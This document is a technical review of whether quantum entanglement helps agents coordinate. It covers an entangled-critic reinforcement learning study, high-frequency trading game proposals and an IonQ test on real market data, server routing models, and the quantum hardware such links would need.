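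In a version of CoinGame where agents see only part of the grid, training was up to 17.8% faster with the entangled critic than with a centralised quantum critic. When agents could see everything, the entangled critic reached the same score 10.8% sooner than a classical critic split between the agents. In a maze task, agents trained with the entangled critic reached the goal in as few as 9 steps, compared with 17 for a centralised classical critic.

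The contribution of entanglement itself is less clear. In the partly visible CoinGame, the system with the best Bell state reached a score of 25 about 10.7% sooner than the same system with no entanglement between agents, and both ended slightly above 26. With two of the other Bell states, the system never reached 25. Yet an operation on one agent's qubit can turn any Bell state into any other, and the first trainable layer of that agent's circuit could perform that operation. No Bell state gives the critic an ability that the others lack, so the differences between them must come from how training went.

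"Faster" here means fewer training rounds, not less computing time. With the whole grid visible, simulating the entangled version took about 3.5 hours, compared with about 5.5 minutes for the split classical critic. DeRieux and Saad also report that the server needs 25 times fewer trainable parameters (1 instead of 25). When the agents' parts are included, the entangled critic had fewer parameters than the split classical one with the whole grid visible (265 against 913) but more without it (817 against 697).

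DeRieux and Saad do not compare their system with agents who share random numbers. The comparison would not show a quantum advantage in coordination, because the trained agents use only private randomness when they act.

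## Would entangled coordination pay in practice?

Entanglement can help only if the agents must decide before a message could arrive. Even a one-way message makes it redundant. If Bob learns Alice's input and action in time, he can choose his own action with the same probabilities as under an entangled strategy. Alice doesn't need a message from Bob because, by no-signalling, the probabilities of her actions don't depend on his input.

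### When a message would arrive too late

Li and colleagues write this condition as $T_{\text{loc}} < T_{\text{comm}}$, where $T_{\text{loc}}$ is the time an agent has to decide and $T_{\text{comm}}$ is the time a message takes. The standard example comes from Ding and Jiang's *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy* (2024). A trading firm has one server at the New York Stock Exchange's data centre and another at Nasdaq's, 56.3 km away. Light takes about 188 microseconds to cover that distance in a vacuum, and longer in optical fibre. High-frequency traders sometimes act within microseconds, so each server has to trade before a message from the other could arrive.

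The two signals must also arrive at nearly the same time. If the Nasdaq server receives its signal a millisecond after the other server does, a message about the first signal could already have reached it.

Li and colleagues give rough timescales for three possible uses. The last column shows how long the odds and payoffs stay the same:

| Use | Time to decide | Time for a message | Time before the game changes |
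|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | 1–10 µs | over 100 µs | 1–10 s |
| Power grid control | 1–10 ms | 100 ms–1 s | over 1 min |
| Network load balancing | 1–10 µs | 10 µs–10 ms | 10 ms–10 s |

The speed of light is the main obstacle in only some of these cases. Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so most of the delay in grid control comes from processing, security measures and slow networks. A grid operator could reduce this delay with a faster conventional link, which would probably be easier to build than a quantum one.

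Ding and Xu (2026), in *Quantum Telepathy*, add cases where messages cannot get through, such as drones mapping an underwater cave with thick rock between them. But the rock would also block new entangled photons, so the drones would need to carry stored pairs. The ytterbium atoms in Li and colleagues' hardware design keep a quantum state for about eight seconds, which is much too short for such a mission.

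### The 2024 trading proposal

Ding and Jiang consider a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell. It trades one stock at the New York Stock Exchange and a related stock at Nasdaq, with a server at each exchange. Each server sends its buy and sell orders one after the other, and the first is slightly more likely to go through, so the server has to choose which to send first.

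The two stocks usually move together, so the firm reduces its risk if one server buys first and the other sells first. Each server also watches for a sign that the stocks have started to move in opposite directions, in which case both should make the same choice. Ding and Jiang assign these payoffs:

| Servers that see the sign | Same choice | Different choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
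| One | β | 1 − β |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

When $\beta = 0$, this is the CHSH game with the labels changed. In this case, if each server independently sees the sign with probability $p$, entanglement helps when $p$ is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

Ding and Jiang work through the case $p = \beta = 0.3$. The best fixed plan earns 0.79 on average, and perfect entanglement would earn about 0.812. If each server loses 5% of its photons, the entangled payoff falls to about 0.792, which removes about nine tenths of the gain. If each server loses more than about 5.9%, the gain disappears.

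In any two-agent game with two inputs each, entanglement can help only if at least two thirds of the photons reach each server. With ordinary fibre and a photon source halfway between the exchanges, only about a third would arrive.

As an alternative, Ding and Jiang propose quantum memories, devices such as trapped atoms that store qubits. A detector between the exchanges signals when two memories are entangled, so the servers can prepare pairs in advance and know which ones are usable. They estimate that one memory at each exchange would provide about 240 pairs per second, and that about 4,300 at each would provide a million pairs per second.

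The proposal was a toy model with assumed payoffs, and Ding and Jiang called for an analysis based on real data. They also disclosed that a patent includes the paper's ideas.

### A test with real market data

Zhu, Pankovich and colleagues at IonQ, a company that sells quantum computers and networking equipment, published such an analysis in November 2026, titled *Testing Quantum Advantage in High-Frequency Trading with Market-Derived Nonlocal Games*. They started from an existing kind of trading strategy and used historical prices to work out the game it creates.

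The agents use arbitrage, buying a stock on one exchange and selling it on another where the price is briefly higher. Agent A watches NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX, and agent B watches NYSE Arca and Nasdaq. Both follow the shares of AMD, Intel and Micron, and they can interfere with each other on NYSE Arca. The data cover the twenty most volatile trading days in the team's records, from August 2024 to March 2026.

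Zhu and colleagues divided each day into 100-millisecond windows. In each window, an agent's input is the stock in which it sees an opportunity, if any, and its action is to trade or hold back. The team counted how often each pair of inputs occurred. They then replayed the records with only A trading, only B trading and both trading, and averaged the profits for each pair of inputs. This gave them the probabilities and payoffs of a nonlocal game.

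Each agent makes a yes-or-no choice for each of three stocks, so it has eight fixed plans. A computer can check all 64 combinations of two agents' plans to find the exact classical optimum, which shared randomness cannot improve. The team then used the NPA hierarchy to calculate an upper bound on what entangled strategies could achieve. If the bound exceeded the classical optimum, they searched for an entangled strategy and tested it in a trading simulation.

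At the measured market conditions, there was no resolved gap between the quantum bound and the classical optimum. This is a strong negative result for this game because the bound covers every possible entangled strategy.

The reason is that entanglement can help only when the agents see opportunities in different stocks, which happened in just 6 of the 4,173 non-empty windows in the records. Without such windows, the game splits into a separate problem for each stock, and the agents can do just as well without entanglement by drawing a pair of actions for each stock in advance.

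The agents' trades also affected each other very little. When both traded the same stock within a millisecond, competition for the same shares cost them at most $2.60 per collision on average, with a standard error of $1.10. There were 388 such collisions in the twenty days, so eliminating this cost would have saved the agents at most about $1,000. Trading in one stock also moved the prices of the others slightly, which might have been worth about one cent to an agent trading a second stock.

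Zhu and colleagues then strengthened these effects to see when an advantage would appear. They added artificial price quotes so that the agents saw different stocks much more often. They also imposed a fee when both agents traded the same stock and a bonus when they traded different ones:

| | Measured | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty windows on 9 April 2025 | 359 | 2,221 |
| Windows with different stocks on that day | 1 | 1,332 |
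| Cost if both trade the same stock | at most $2.60 | $200 |
| Bonus if they trade different stocks | about $0.01 | $50 |
| Gain from entanglement | none resolved | 8% |

The 8% is the gain over the best classical strategy in the simulation of 9 April. Across all twenty modified days, the average gain was 9.4%. With a bonus of $1, the smallest tested, entanglement gave no advantage at any fee.

The strengthened game closely resembles Brandenburger and La Mura's three-asset example. As in that example, entangled agents never collide and collect the bonus 12.5% more often than the best classical agents. On 9 April, the bonus supplies about nine tenths of their payoff. The fee must also be large. If the bonus is $50 and the fee is no more than about $100, the agents would do better to ignore the risk of collisions and always trade.

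The test favours the entangled agents in two ways. Its windows last 100 milliseconds, more than 500 times as long as light needs to travel between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, and its classical agents do not send messages. If the agents' signals arrive at different times within a window, a message about the first signal could reach the second agent before it has to act.

The calculated game also limits each agent to one stock per window. Only entangled agents need this limit, because they share just one pair per window. On the original records, lifting the limit raised the best classical earnings by 4.1% on 9 April and by 22% on the day with the fewest opportunities.

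The negative result covers one arbitrage strategy with three stocks, not Ding and Jiang's hedging problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest applying the method to strategies that predict prices or limit risk.

### Sending jobs to two servers

Ferreira da Silva and Wehner make a more detailed case for entanglement in their routing study, although they also use a model instead of operating data. Both work at Delft Networks, a quantum networking company, and at the research institute QuTech. They study the task on which Gardiner and colleagues trained their routers, where splitting a pair of jobs between two servers shortens waiting but interrupts background work.

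In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, Ferreira da Silva and Wehner judged the routers by how often they made the ideal choice. Classical routers did so about 76.2% of the time and entangled routers about 81.5%, but the classical figure came from a numerical search and might not have been the best possible. In 2026 they proved that cut-off rules are the best fixed plans, which gave them a reliable upper limit for classical routers, including those that share randomness.

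Even where entanglement saves the most waiting, with about 20% of pairs split, a simple classical plan does almost as well. One router always uses the same server, and the other switches to the second server only for jobs longer than about 1.6 units. A shared random bit swaps the servers from pair to pair to keep their loads equal. The study's formulas give these average waits, where one unit is the length of an average job:

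| Routers | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Simple classical plan | 5.28 |
| Entangled | about 5.20 |
| Each knows both job lengths | about 4.92 |

Classical routers could also reach the entangled routers' average wait by splitting about 22% of the pairs instead of 20%. In the study's example of a background task that speeds up the longer it runs, the extra splitting would reduce background output by only about 0.8%, so entanglement improves the trade-off very little in this case.

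Ferreira da Silva and Wehner also simulated jobs that arrive separately at the two routers. Across 30 settings, the largest savings ranged from about 5% under light traffic to 14% under heavy traffic, and reached about 18% when jobs came in bursts. With steady random arrivals, the average savings were between 3% and 7%.

The classical comparison in these simulations is less convincing. Entangled routers need a common clock so that they measure matching qubits, and jobs wait for the next tick. The simulated classical routers also hold jobs until the tick, although they could send each one on immediately. The simulations therefore do not show that entangled routers would beat classical routers that avoid this delay.

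### What the hardware must do

Li and colleagues set out the quality of entangled pairs, the speed of measurement and the number of pairs per second that a quantum link would need to achieve. Most of the researchers work at Nanofiber Quantum Technologies (NanoQT), which develops quantum networking hardware.

Errors in the shared state and in the measurements both weaken the correlations. If the state's infidelity is $\epsilon_s$ and each measurement gives the wrong result with probability $\epsilon_m$, the combined error is

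$$\epsilon = 1 - \Big(1 - \tfrac43\epsilon_s\Big)(1 - 2\epsilon_m)^2.$$

In the CHSH game, entanglement helps only if $\epsilon$ is below about 29%. Games with smaller advantages require a lower $\epsilon$. In Ding and Jiang's example with $p = \beta = 0.3$, it must be below about 7%.

Ding and Xu argue that this application suits early quantum hardware because any violation of the classical limit counts as an advantage, so the devices need not be perfect. Any violation is enough in a physics experiment, but a firm also has to recover the cost of the equipment, which depends on the size of the advantage.

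The measurement must finish before the agent has to act. In trading, this leaves at most a few microseconds to choose a basis and read the qubit.

The required pair rate depends on how many rounds the agents need to show that their success is not luck. If the classical limit on the winning probability is $\omega_C$, the probability that classical agents win at least $v$ of $m$ rounds is at most

$$\sum_{k=v}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, \omega_C^{\,k}\,(1-\omega_C)^{m-k}.$$

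Li and colleagues set $v$ to the number of wins expected with entanglement and look for the smallest $m$ that brings this probability below a chosen level, such as 5%. Dividing $m$ by the time before the game changes gives the required rate.

With a combined error of 6.1%, about 70 rounds of the CHSH game are enough to distinguish the entangled strategy from the best classical one. In Ding and Jiang's example, the same error would leave an expected payoff of about 0.793, compared with the classical 0.790, and distinguishing the two would take roughly 40,000 rounds.

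The agents gain on average from the first round, whether or not they can prove it. If the same game recurs every day, they can combine evidence across days. But the market may not provide enough rounds within any one period. In Zhu and colleagues' original records, a non-empty window occurred about once every two minutes, whereas Li and colleagues expect trading conditions to stay the same for only 1 to 10 seconds.

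### What exists and what is still a design

Li and colleagues propose a link that would support about 8,000 decisions per second over 50 km of fibre. Each end would hold 250 ytterbium atoms next to an optical cavity, a device that helps to collect the light they emit. An attempt to entangle two atoms would succeed about 0.77% of the time and occupy them for 244 microseconds, mostly while they waited for light to travel. With 250 atoms at each end, this gives

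$$\frac{250 \times 0.0077}{244\ \mu\text{s}} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ pairs per second}.$$

These figures come from calculations and simulations, and nobody has built the complete system. Researchers have demonstrated some of the parts separately:

| Requirement | Demonstrated | Proposed by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled memories over a long distance | 25 km and 35 km of installed fibre | 50 km of fibre |
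| Pair rate over such distances | below what trading needs | 7,900 per second |
| Measurement time | 10–100 µs in diamond memories; 0.1–1 µs in superconducting circuits | 0.87 µs in ytterbium atoms |
| Combined error | not reported for a complete trading link | below 6.1% |

No single system in the table combines long distance, fast measurement and a high pair rate. Diamond memories have worked over tens of kilometres but are slow to measure. Superconducting circuits are fast to measure, but their demonstrated links are only metres long and they have no efficient connection to optical fibre.

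Some uses would need far fewer pairs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 1-millisecond windows would require at most 1,000 pairs per second. With the 100-millisecond windows in their test, 10 per second would be enough. For arbitrage of this kind, the main problem is therefore that better coordination earns so little, which a faster source of pairs would not change.

### Fixed roles, shared seeds and messages

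Ding and Xu say that high-frequency trading servers currently follow fixed rules that use only local information. These rules take almost no resources to coordinate, and when Zhu and colleagues tested such rules on real data, they found no detectable room for entanglement to improve on the payoff of the best one.

A shared random seed is also easy to provide. It hides a team's pattern from an opponent, and it helps the team meet an average target by mixing plans that fall on either side of that target.

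Waiting for a message can be better than using entanglement if the task is slow enough. In the routing model, where one unit of time is the average job's duration, routers that know both job lengths save 0.28 units more waiting than entangled routers do. Sending the message is therefore better if it delays each job by less than 0.28 units. A message takes about 0.5 milliseconds to travel over 100 km of fibre, so waiting for it would be better whenever the average job takes more than about 1.8 milliseconds. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner exclude such messages from their comparison and leave them for future work.

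Waiting costs much more in trading. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, when both agents traded the same stock, they earned $18.30 on average if prices reached them instantly and competition between them was ignored. With a delay of 100 microseconds, this fell to $4.20, and with 375 microseconds they lost $0.20. Waiting for a message between the exchanges would therefore eliminate most or all of the profit.

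By the same figures, each microsecond of delay costs about 14 cents on average over the first 100 microseconds. If a delay in deciding costs as much as a delay in receiving prices, a quantum device that takes 19 microseconds to make a measurement would lose more than the $2.60 that the agents could save by avoiding a collision.
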